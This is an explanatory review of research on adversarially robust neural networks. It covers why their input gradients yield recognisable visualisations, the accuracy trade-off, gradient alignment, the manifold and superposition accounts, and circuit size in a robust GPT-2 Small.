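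On the standard network, the results mostly resembled the starting image or showed abstract patterns. On the robust network, recognisable features appeared, and each neuron produced the same kind of feature from different photographs and from noise. This consistency matters because a picture that depended mainly on its starting point would reveal little about the neuron.

Engstrom and colleagues also optimised images for two randomly chosen neurons, starting from plain grey, and compared them with the test photographs that produced the highest and lowest responses. The feature in each optimised image also appeared in the photographs that excited the neuron most. Two neurons are a very small sample, and the researchers judged the match by eye, but the photographs were at least independent of the optimisation.

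Engstrom and colleagues also claimed that the robust network's images are clearer than even regularised images from standard networks. They compared them with two sets of pictures. The first came from *Feature Visualization* and showed neurons in the same layer of GoogLeNet, made with the Fourier basis and decorrelated colours. Olah and colleagues had written that these neurons "do not seem to correspond to particularly meaningful semantic ideas". For the second set, Engstrom and colleagues used random shifts and rotations to visualise the first four neurons of that layer in VGG16, an older convolutional network. They chose VGG16 because its images looked best among the standard networks they tried.

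This comparison is less well controlled than the one with the plain search. GoogLeNet and VGG16 differ from ResNet-50 in design, and the full ImageNet has a thousand classes instead of nine. A stricter test would apply the 2017 recipe to a standard ResNet-50 trained on the same photographs as the robust one. The choice of layer also matters, since many of the clearest images in *Feature Visualization* come from the middle of the network. The experiment supports the claim about plain ascent well, but it does not show how much of the remaining advantage comes from robust training.

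The same search can edit a photograph if it stops early. Engstrom and colleagues stopped as soon as the chosen neuron responded more strongly than every other neuron in the layer. One neuron added stripes to the animals in random photographs, and another added red limbs, while the rest of the picture stayed recognisable. They also reconstructed a recognisable version of a photograph from the layer's responses to it.

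### Robustness as a prior on the network

Engstrom and colleagues also argue that these images are better evidence about a network than regularised images are. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A prior on the image obscures the network, because a viewer cannot tell which parts of the picture come from the prior.
2. Adversarial training is a prior on the network. It makes the network ignore small perturbations, which people ignore too, and so encourages it to use features that people use.
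3. A search on a robust network needs no prior on the image, so the picture depends on the network alone.

The worry about image priors is more serious for features that people cannot see than for visible ones. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests with altered training classes, visible features still appeared even with a strong prior.

Engstrom and colleagues explain how training can act as a prior by comparing adversarial training to convolutional layers. Convolutional layers build in the assumption that an object means the same thing wherever it appears, and adversarial training builds in the assumption that tiny changes to the pixels don't change what an image means. This is a reasonable description, but a network could ignore the same tiny changes that people ignore and still rely on different features from the ones people use.

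In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained a network with L∞ perturbations to tell horses from zebras, and followed its gradient to turn photographs of zebras into horses. The results did not look like horses, apparently because the network had associated horses with blue sky. Small perturbations cannot remove a blue sky that fills much of the picture, so adversarial training does not penalise the network for using it. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the failure to the task, which was easy enough to solve from the background, and expect richer datasets to prevent the problem. The failure also counts in favour of the method, because the odd pictures revealed that the network was relying on the background.

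The picture also depends partly on the choice of starting image, the number of steps and the measure of distance that defines the steepest direction. The agreement between results from different starting images suggests that the starting image has little effect on which feature appears. Engstrom and colleagues did not report how the pictures change with the number of steps or the measure of distance.

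A more serious limitation is that a robust network is a different network from the standard one. Suppose robust training removed the invisible patterns from the unit in the linear example. Plain ascent would then give a clean and complete picture of the new unit, but the picture would not show how the invisible patterns affect the original one. Someone who has to explain a standard network already in use therefore cannot explain a robust copy instead, unless they are free to replace the standard network with the copy.

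All of this evidence came from looking at pictures. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 survey of adversarial robustness, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues pointed out that claims about the human alignment of robust networks came mostly from visualisations, and said they knew of no formal validation. They called for large experiments with human subjects and a precise definition of alignment. Researchers have since run tests with people, including tests of whether robust networks' visualisations help people predict a unit's response.

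### The loss of accuracy

The robust networks in these experiments were worse at classifying ordinary photographs. The figures from Engstrom and colleagues, in which the attack is an L2 perturbation of length up to 3, are these:

| Dataset | Network | Unaltered photographs | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | Standard ResNet-50 | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Robust ResNet-50 | 92.39% | 81.91% |
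| ImageNet | Standard ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| ImageNet | Robust ResNet-50 | 57.90% | 35.16% |

On Restricted ImageNet, the error rate rose from about 2% to 7.6%. On ImageNet, the robust network got 42% of the photographs wrong. These results are from 2019, and how much accuracy drops depends on the training method and on ε. Robust networks are also less confident. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), their confidence in the CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly is 60–70%, while standard networks often reach 95% or more.

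Tsipras and colleagues proved that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1, and one feature agrees with y 95% of the time. The other d features each have a mean of ηy and a variance of 1, where η is tiny, so each is almost useless by itself. But with d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses only their average is right more than 99% of the time. An adversary who may shift every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can reverse the sign of each weak feature's mean, which drops that classifier's accuracy below 1%. The same shift is too small to flip the first feature, which is always +1 or −1.

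The theorem covers every possible classifier for this task. If its error rate on unaltered data is at most δ, then its accuracy against the adversary is at most

pδ / (1 − p)

where p is the reliability of the strong feature. With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ. A classifier that is right 99% of the time can therefore be right at most 19% of the time under attack, and one that is right 96% of the time at most 76%. More training data would not help, because the conflict lies in the task and not in the sample. Whether photographs are like this is a separate, empirical question. Tsipras and colleagues found that with only a few training images, adversarial training can even raise ordinary accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits, and that the loss appears as the dataset grows.

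Ilyas and colleagues argue that a standard network gets part of its accuracy from features that people cannot see. If so, a robust network may be both less accurate and easier to interpret partly because it no longer uses those features.

### Generating images with one classifier

Santurkar and colleagues went further and used a robust classifier to generate images. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the training images of each class, after shrinking the larger images to a quarter of their width and height. A random sample from this distribution looks like a blurry arrangement of the colours typical of the class. For ImageNet, they then took 60 gradient steps from the sample towards the class, limiting the total change to 40. The starting samples already contain information about the class, so the final images do not come from the network alone.

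They evaluated the images with the Inception Score, which uses a separate ImageNet classifier, Inception. Let p(y|x) be the probabilities that Inception gives for image x, and p(y) their average over all the generated images. The score is

exp( average over x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The score is high if Inception is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. If Inception gave every image the same probabilities, the score would be 1, and if it were certain about every image and the images covered 1,000 classes evenly, the score would be 1,000. The table compares the robust classifier with BigGAN, then the leading image generator. BigGAN learned to make images that a second network could not tell from real ones.

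| Images | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, ImageNet | FID, ImageNet (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 11.2 | 331.9 | not given |
| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 | 36.0 |

The robust classifier beat BigGAN on the ImageNet Inception Score but lost on CIFAR-10, and its FID on ImageNet was almost five times as high. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are in effect large adversarial examples, which often transfer between networks, so Inception may classify them confidently for reasons unrelated to how they look. A set of fooling images that people could not recognise might also get a high Inception Score. The FID favours BigGAN because BigGAN was trained to produce images that are hard to distinguish from real ones. Image sizes also differed, at 224 pixels across for the robust classifier and 256 for BigGAN.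 At 128 pixels, BigGAN's Inception Score was only 166.5.

Neither number measures whether people can recognise the images, which is what the claim about interpretability depends on. The samples themselves are better evidence, because Santurkar and colleagues selected them randomly throughout rather than picking the best. They were uneven. A conference reviewer, whose comments are on NeurIPS's page for *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), found a number of the images very noisy and thought that some looked like blends of several pictures. It is still remarkable that gradient ascent on a classifier could compete with a dedicated generator on any measure. The classifier correctly labelled only 45% of ImageNet photographs, so it had learned what many classes look like but could not reliably tell them apart.

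The same method worked, to varying degrees, for other tasks. To fill a hole in a photograph, the program maximised the score of the correct class and penalised changes outside the hole. Failed attempts often looked plausible too, but differed from the original. To sharpen small images, the program started from an enlarged copy and stayed close to it. The result was only slightly better than ordinary interpolation on the usual measure of pixel error (21.53 against 21.30, higher is better), although it looked sharper around the object. The researchers could also paint features such as grass or sky into a photograph by maximising the activation of single neurons inside a marked region.

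### Beyond standard adversarial training

If the effect came from some detail of adversarial training, it would say little about robustness in general. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested another way of making a network robust. Perceptually aligned gradients are input gradients that highlight or build structure a person recognises. The method, randomised smoothing, replaces a network f with its average response to noisy copies of the image:

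f̂(x) = average of f(x + noise), with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ

Averaging gives a guarantee that adversarial training lacks. If p₁ and p₂ are the smoothed probabilities of the two leading classes, the prediction cannot change for any perturbation shorter than

(σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, this length is about 0.64. In practice, one has to estimate the average from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

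Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with added noise, without adversarial examples. At each of 300 steps, they averaged the gradient of the class's logit over 20 noisy copies of the image, and they limited the total change to 40. The resulting images resembled the target class, much like those from an adversarially trained network, while a standard network again produced noise. The images often lacked an overall layout. For example, one made for "solar dish" showed several overlapping dishes. With noise of σ = 1, the images tended to show a single object, while with σ = 0.25, parts of the object were scattered around the picture.

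This is good evidence that the effect does not require adversarial training, but the search was not free of constraints in the same sense as before. Averaging the response over noisy copies also regularises a visualisation, and Ghiasi and colleagues used it on standard transformers. The noise here was very strong, with a typical length of about 194 at σ = 0.5, nearly five times the distance the image was allowed to move. The improvement could come from training on noise, from averaging during the search, or from both. Searching a standard network with the same averaging would help to separate the two, but the standard network in the comparison was searched without it. Reducing the 20 copies to one made the images only slightly less developed, but this does not rule out an effect of averaging, because the program draws new noise at every step and the search still averages over 300 steps.

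Kaur and colleagues also replaced the network with one that combined smoothing with adversarial training. Its robustness guarantees were much better, but its images looked no better.

Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, tested how little robustness is enough. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with L∞ perturbations of different sizes, then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent. The table gives the share of images classified correctly.

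| Largest change per pixel value in training | No attack | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

The network in the second row lost no accuracy and had little protection against the strongest attack, but its input gradients still followed the objects in the photographs. When the researchers allowed changes of up to 32/255, the adversarially trained networks turned a cat into a dog and a frog into a deer. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that networks can have aligned gradients without being very robust. The table supports this only for attacks several times larger than those used in training. Against an attack of 4/255, the weakly trained network was right about a third of the time,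 while the standard one was almost never right.

They also made one of the few measurements in this early work, using networks trained only on species names to draw a box around the bird in a photograph. A standard ResNet-50 placed the box acceptably, with an overlap of more than half, on 60.4% of the photographs. The network with the weakest adversarial training did so on 77.9%, and the one with the strongest on 69.9%. Classification accuracy was 81.1% for the standard network, 78.7% with the weakest adversarial training and 70.0% with the strongest. This suggests that a small amount of adversarial training gives most of the benefit with little loss of classification accuracy, although finding an object is a much easier test than showing what a neuron detects.

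The effect also appears in a weaker form in segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. Sandoval-Segura (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained two such networks on adversarial examples and used them to fill a square hole of 100 × 100 pixels in photographs. They usually filled it with plausible colours and shapes, such as the missing windows of an airliner, while an ordinary segmentation network produced high-frequency patterns. Neither robust network could produce a human face, and one of them produced a convincing right headlight on a car but not a left one. When used to generate a whole image that matched a map of cars and people, the same network filled the car regions with a jumble of wheels and windows.

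In a third network, only the part that extracts features was trained adversarially, while the layers that label the pixels had ordinary training. This network resisted attacks fairly well but did not fill the holes convincingly, so robust features in one part of a network may not be enough. Sandoval-Segura found the images less realistic than those from Santurkar and colleagues' classifiers and could not say why. Limited computing resources cut the adversarial training short, at nine passes through the data for one network and three for the other, which may partly explain the difference.

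Perceptually aligned gradients also seem to lead to robustness. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained networks directly to have aligned gradients, and the networks became significantly more robust.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) trains a classifier adversarially so that its gradient can steer an image generator towards a chosen class, because the resulting changes are expected to look like features of that class. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) compares robust and standard networks using an architecture that separates the choice of active units from the values they pass on, and finds that adversarial training makes different classes use more distinct sets of units. Neither paper repeats the 2019 experiment on single neurons.

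*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tests a stronger claim, that robust classifiers divide images into classes as people do. It searches for pictures that two classifiers assign to different target classes. The search uses no gradients and is limited to BigGAN's images to keep the pictures natural. People agreed with one another about what the pictures showed, but individual robust networks mostly matched their answers no better than chance. A person could agree with at most one of the two classifiers on each picture the search was looking for, so the test does not measure how common disagreement is in ordinary photographs.

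## Why robust training changes input gradients

Robust training can make a gradient readable without strengthening any visible feature. In the linear example, the unit's score was v + 0.05 (u₁ + … + u₁₀,₀₀₀), and the visible pattern v made up about 4% of the gradient's squared length. If training cuts each invisible coefficient from 0.05 to 0.005 and leaves the visible one at 1, the unit responds to v exactly as before. But the gradient's squared length falls from 26 to 1 + 10,000 × 0.005² = 1.25, and the visible share rises to 1/1.25, or 80%. A gradient step of length 1 then changes the visible pattern by about 0.9 instead of 0.2.

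### Why an L2 adversary penalises long gradients

For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by about ∇L·δ. Of all perturbations of length ε, the one that points along the gradient raises the loss most, by ε‖∇L‖. The worst loss within the ball is therefore approximately

L(x, y) + ε‖∇L(x, y)‖

and adversarial training resembles ordinary training with a penalty on the length of the gradient. The approximation gets worse as ε grows, because the gradient changes within the ball. An L∞ adversary penalises the sum of the gradient's absolute values instead.

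*An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (Noack, Ahern and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar argument about the network's output. To flip the decision, an attack has to change the output probabilities by some minimum amount. If the derivatives of those probabilities are small enough, then to a first approximation no perturbation of length ε can change them by that much.

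The penalty treats all directions alike, so it does not by itself explain why the invisible coefficients should shrink more than the visible one. The difference comes from combining it with the need for accuracy. In the version of the example with two classes, the visible direction had a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and each invisible direction had a mean of 0.0005 and a variance of 0.01. A linear classifier that minimises its squared error plus λ times the squared length of its weights gives each direction a weight proportional to

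mean / (variance + λ)

With λ = 0.1, this is about 0.91 for the visible direction and 0.0045 for each invisible one. The ratio between them rises from 20 to 200, so each invisible direction has shrunk tenfold relative to the visible one, as assumed above. The penalty is small compared with a variance of 1 but ten times as large as a variance of 0.01, so it mainly suppresses directions in which images vary little.

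In this example, the cut lowers accuracy on unaltered data only slightly, from about 87% to 85%. When an adversary can add a perturbation of length 0.25, accuracy is 49% for the original classifier and 77% for the penalised one.

The argument applies most directly to class scores, because the loss gradient is a weighted sum of the logit gradients. Training doesn't directly penalize the gradient of a neuron inside the network, so two neurons could have large, noisy gradients that cancel out in every logit. Engstrom and colleagues still found readable images for single neurons, so robust training must usually affect the gradients of internal neurons more than this argument requires.

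### Gradients and the data manifold

The penalty removes directions in which images hardly vary, which suggests an explanation based on the data manifold. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, tested whether robust training moves gradients closer to this manifold. They trained a generative model to compress and reconstruct images, and took the distance between an image and its reconstruction as the image's distance from the manifold. On handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, adversarial examples for robust networks were closer to the manifold than those for standard networks. Training against stronger attacks brought them even closer.

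Tanay and Griffin proposed that a classifier's decision boundary can be tilted. Kim and colleagues suggested that adversarial training removes this tilt, which would explain why it changes input gradients. They reproduced the effect with two clouds of points in a plane, but offered the explanation as a conjecture for real networks.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, turned the idea into two definitions. Near an image x, a flat surface called the tangent space approximates the manifold. Let P be the projection onto it. Random noise u then splits into an on-manifold part, Pu, and an off-manifold part, u_off = u − Pu. A function f is off-manifold robust, with constant ρ₁, if

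average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² / average of (f(x + u) − f(x))² ≤ ρ₁

This means that the off-manifold part of the noise causes only a small share of the change in f. The gradient of f has on-manifold alignment, with constant ρ₂, if

‖∇f(x) − P∇f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ ρ₂

At ρ₂ = 0, the gradient lies entirely in the tangent space.

For very small Gaussian noise the two properties are the same, with ρ₁ = ρ₂. The proof takes three steps:

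1. For small noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately ∇f(x)·u. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every pixel, the average of the square of this is σ²‖∇f(x)‖².
2. Only the off-manifold part of the gradient reacts to u_off, so the corresponding average is σ²‖∇f(x) − P∇f(x)‖².
3. Dividing the second average by the first cancels σ² and leaves the ratio in the definition of alignment. The approximation becomes exact as σ goes to zero.

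If we treat the visible direction of the linear example as the manifold, robust training lowers both constants from 25/26 (about 0.96) to 0.25/1.25 (0.2). For larger noise, the equivalence depends on how sharply the manifold curves, because a long step away from one part of a curved surface may land on another part.

The theorem is a geometric result, and it does not explain why training would produce off-manifold robustness or why people would recognise a gradient that lies on the manifold.

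### The signal manifold

To connect the geometry with recognition, Srinivas and colleagues considered the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible classifier, which uses the true probability of each image within each class. They split every image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which is statistically independent of the class. If photographs show cats and dogs against the same range of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor.

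Let p(x|i) be the probability of image x in class i. With equally common classes, the gradient of the optimal classifier's log-probability for class i is

∇log p(i|x) = ∇log p(x|i) − Σⱼ p(j|x) ∇log p(x|j)

The distractor contributes the same amount, d, to ∇log p(x|j) for every class j. Since the probabilities p(j|x) add up to one, its total contribution to the input gradient is d − d = 0. Following the gradient therefore changes only the signal, and Srinivas and colleagues say that the gradient lies on the signal manifold. They hypothesise that people find a gradient meaningful exactly when it lies on this manifold.

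Their own examples show the limits of the idea. A plain handwritten digit has no distractor, because its background is blank. In a dataset with many varied classes, almost any background is informative about the class, so everything is signal and the gradient need not single out the object. The network that associated horses with blue sky is a similar case. The sky was informative in its training photographs, so even an optimal classifier for those photographs would have used it.

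Srinivas and colleagues also needed a reason to expect real robust networks to behave like the optimal classifier. They considered training with a penalty on the squared gradient length, which splits into two parts:

λ‖∇f‖² = λ‖∇f on the manifold‖² + λ‖∇f off the manifold‖²

The training images lie on the manifold, so the network needs the on-manifold part to tell them apart. Shrinking that part raises the classification loss, but shrinking the off-manifold part does not. In linear models with such a penalty, the weights are a weighted sum of the training images. If the images lie in a flat subspace, so do the weights, and perturbations at right angles to it do not change the model's output.

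### Tests against a diffusion model

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 using either a gradient penalty, added noise or adversarial examples, each at many strengths. They used an autoencoder to estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image. They then perturbed the images by a fixed length in random directions inside and outside that space, and measured how much the output changed.

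Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to off-manifold perturbations than to on-manifold ones. As robust training got stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. With even stronger training, on-manifold sensitivity also fell and accuracy dropped steeply. The pattern was the same for all three training methods, which fits Kaur and colleagues' finding that networks trained on noise also have aligned gradients.

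The comparison is a weaker test than the definitions suggest. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, of which 128 are inside the estimated tangent space and 2,944, or 23 times as many, are outside it. If a network reacts equally to random perturbations of both kinds, about 96% of its gradient's squared length is off the manifold. A network can therefore react less to off-manifold perturbations even when most of its gradient lies off the manifold.

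A second test compared the gradients with a diffusion model, which had learned the distribution of images independently of the classifiers. From such a model one can compute the score, the direction in which a small change makes an image most rapidly more probable:

score = (D(x) − x) / σ²

Here D(x) is the model's denoised version of x for noise of standard deviation σ. Srinivas and colleagues displayed the score and the classifier's gradient as images and measured their similarity with LPIPS. This metric compares two images by AlexNet's responses to them, and it agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity.

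On CIFAR-10 the similarity rose with robustness, reached a peak and then declined. Networks trained on ImageNet-64, a version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 pixel images, showed the same rise and fall. The researchers distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Reaction to off-manifold changes | Reaction to on-manifold changes | Accuracy | Similarity of gradient and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Strong | Strong | High | Low |
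| Bayes-aligned robustness | Weak | Still strong | Still high | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Weak | Weakening | Falls steeply | Declining |

A plausible cause of the decline is that, once the off-manifold part of the gradient is small, a stronger penalty can only shorten the gradient further by reducing the on-manifold part, which carries the information about the classes. The linear example doesn't reproduce this decline. It has only one visible pattern, whose share keeps rising towards 99.75% as λ grows. If images contained several, the formula above would first reduce the weight of those that vary least, perhaps whiskers or thin outlines, and leave coarse patches of colour. The gradient would then stay on the manifold while resembling the score less and less.

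In one experiment on the signal manifold, Srinivas and colleagues added a letter "A" above or below each handwritten digit as a distractor. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

"Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients? An Explanation via Off-Manifold Robustness" acknowledges that it has no rigorous proof that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness. Its argument about the penalty assumes that a network's behaviour on and off the manifold can be adjusted separately. That argument also concerns the data manifold, while the theory of recognisable gradients concerns the signal manifold, whose link to human perception remains a hypothesis. The score, which is the gradient of the data's log probability density, is only a stand-in for the optimal classifier's gradient.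 It reflects everything that makes an image probable, including the background, so a gradient that perfectly ignored a distractor would match it poorly.

### Robustness and superposition

The manifold account treats the network as a single function of the pixels. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in how the network stores features. In superposition, features share neurons, so an adversary can change a target feature by slightly activating all the features that overlap with it. If feature i overlaps with the target by aᵢ and the adversary activates it by δᵢ, the target changes by the sum of the products aᵢδᵢ. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear example, with overlaps in place of the invisible coefficients. Superposition also explains why the perturbation looks like noise, since the features involved may be otherwise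 unrelated.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on a very small network that compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them. Each feature is zero most of the time, and the rarer the features are, the more of them the network stores. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to attack, except where features form pairs that point in opposite directions. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced superposition. The average overlap between features was about twice as large in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

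Researchers can't set the amount of superposition in a real network because nobody knows its true features. Gorton and Lewis therefore tested whether robustness affects superposition in ResNet-18, but not the reverse. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of networks that had been trained on ImageNet against L2 perturbations of length 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately, which would follow if those networks had less superposition. Adversarial examples from a multi-step attack also activated more features than ordinary images, with an average of 351 compared with 126 in the last group of layers.

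Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason for the better reconstruction, but one possibility is that a robust network's activity varies in fewer ways. That would make the activity easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct, even if no features overlapped in either network.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different measure and got a more complicated answer. They also train a sparse autoencoder on a layer, then calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activity. The number of effective features is

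F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares of the activity give F = 4. If one has 97% and the others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition.

In these experiments, the effect of adversarial training on superposition depended on how hard the task was for the size of the network. With two classes, adversarial training could double the number of effective features, but with ten it could reduce the number by as much as 60%. Networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while networks with 512 gained them even with ten classes. If superposition caused adversarial vulnerability, adversarial training should have reduced superposition in every case. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network adds features for defence if it has spare capacity and otherwise has to discard some.

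In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the number of effective features in the early layers by up to half and increased it in the deep layers by up to four times. In narrower versions of the network, the increase in the deep layers was smaller, and at a quarter of the normal width it disappeared. The researchers could not explain every pattern, such as why, on some tasks, mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them.

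The results for ResNet-18 conflict less than they appear to. Sorting ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes is much harder than sorting CIFAR-10 images into ten, so Bereska and colleagues' account predicts that the networks Gorton and Lewis studied would lose features. The measures also differ. An autoencoder may reconstruct a layer more accurately even though the layer's activity is spread over more features. Applying both measures to the same networks would help show whether the results conflict.

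Engstrom and colleagues got their readable images from the second-to-last layer of a large network with only nine classes, where Bereska and colleagues would expect robust training to produce more features. If this pattern carries over, less superposition cannot be why those images are clear. Bereska and colleagues suggest that robust networks might instead replace uninterpretable shortcuts with richer features that are closer to human ones, but their measure only counts features and does not assess how understandable they are.

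### Which features robust networks drop

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the small reconstruction network again to find out what adversarial training removes. Of the 100 input features, 30 were strong, with values multiplied by 6, and 70 were weak, with values multiplied by 0.2, which Elimadi called non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested, while an ordinary network dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels.

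This is less surprising given the sizes of the perturbation and the features. At the highest level of sparsity, the paper's formula gives the adversary a perturbation of length 0.95 on average, almost five times the largest value a weak feature can have. The adversary can therefore outweigh a weak feature, but can change a strong one by only about a sixth. The experiment shows that adversarial training discards features that are small compared with the perturbation, but it doesn't establish that the features lost by image classifiers are of this kind.

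The weak features still carried information relevant to the task, because the network had to reconstruct all 100 features. Dropping them made the reconstruction of unaltered inputs only slightly worse, since omitting a feature thirty times smaller adds about 900 times less to the squared error.

The manifold account instead treats the lost directions as useless for classification, because its argument about the gradient penalty relies on shrinking the off-manifold part of the gradient without making classification worse. However, Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with relabelled images is strong evidence that at least some imperceptible directions are predictive. The experiments on the manifold cannot settle this disagreement, because a 128-dimensional autoencoder leaves out faint patterns whether or not they predict the class. In the linear example, images do vary slightly along the invisible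 directions, so strictly speaking those directions belong to the manifold. The penalty removes them because the variation is so small.

Accuracy results suggest that both kinds of loss occur. Aggarwal and colleagues' weakest adversarial training gave aligned gradients on CIFAR-10 with no loss of accuracy, so whatever it removed was useless or the network could replace it. Engstrom and colleagues' much stronger training on ImageNet lowered accuracy considerably. Some of that drop may come from losing useful features that were too fragile to keep. But under excessive robustness the network also loses on-manifold information, which people may well be able to see, so imperceptible features cannot explain the whole drop.

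### Simpler features and simpler circuits

Even if robust training leaves a network with fewer or cleaner features, the computation that uses them may be no easier to follow. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) tested this on two copies of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. One copy received further ordinary training, and the other received adversarial training with small perturbations of the token embeddings. Both still completed sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the ball to" with the right name more than 99% of the time.

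In the robust copy, 26% fewer autoencoder features were active at the relevant words (1,196 against 1,612). Elimadi then looked for the circuit behind the behaviour, meaning a set of connections that reproduces the behaviour when all other connections carry signals from a sentence with the names swapped. The table shows how many of the 32,491 connections are needed to recover a given share of the behaviour.

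| Share of the behaviour recovered | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust copy offered no advantage for a rough account of the behaviour, but its circuit was up to eight times smaller for a nearly complete one. The search tried only certain sizes, so the figures are upper limits, but the advantage at 90% and 95% held for other strengths of adversarial training and for a second collection of training text. The comparison covered only one well-learned behaviour. On another task, completing a range of years, the robust copy performed clearly worse, so a smaller circuit there could just reflect a weaker skill. The result may not carry over to image classifiers, where adversarial training perturbs pixels.

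### Do aligned gradients make a network robust?

If robust training aligns gradients by removing fragile directions, training a network to have aligned gradients should remove them too. Ganz and colleagues tested this without showing the network any perturbed images. For each training image x and each class y, they chose a target direction g(x, y) and added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

λ Σ_y [1 − cos(∇f_y(x), g(x, y))]

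where f_y is the logit of class y and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. In the simplest version, the target points from x to one arbitrary training image of class y. In the most elaborate, a diffusion model supplies the target. It computes the score of a noisy version of the image for the class and subtracts the score for images in general, which leaves the direction that makes the class itself more probable.

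The penalty depends only on the gradient's direction. This can be enough for robustness, because multiplying every logit by ten makes the gradient ten times longer without changing any decision. In a linear classifier, the ratio between the weights determines how far an image must move to cross the boundary.

The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly, with attacks from AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

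| Network | Training | No attack | L2 attack, length 0.5 | L∞ attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | Aligned with one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| ResNet-18 | Aligned with diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Vision transformer | Standard | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
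| Vision transformer | Aligned with diffusion model | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.10% |
| Vision transformer | Adversarial, L2 | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |

Alignment clearly produced robustness. On the ResNet-18, it reduced accuracy more than adversarial training, but on the vision transformer it outperformed adversarial training on every measure and also improved on standard training. It also did much better on STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, where adversarial training works poorly. Raising λ made the network more robust and the pictures produced by large perturbations more recognisable.

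The role of human perception in this result is less clear. Suppose a network followed the simplest target perfectly, so that the gradient for each class always pointed towards one fixed image r. Each class's logit would then depend only on the distance between x and r, because the gradient of −½‖x − r‖² is r − x. Faint static hardly changes the distance between two quite different images, so such a classifier would resist small attacks, even though people don't recognise a frog by comparing it pixel by pixel with one photograph.

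Noack and colleagues trained networks to match gradients from an adversarially trained network, while also penalising gradient length. As a control, they repeated the training with each target's pixels randomly rearranged, which destroyed its meaning but kept its values. On CIFAR-10, under an L∞ attack of 4/255, the standard network classified 0.74% of images correctly, compared with 29.19% for the network with scrambled targets and 46.64% for the one with intact, smoothed targets. The two networks trained to match targets were both about 85.7% accurate on unaltered images.

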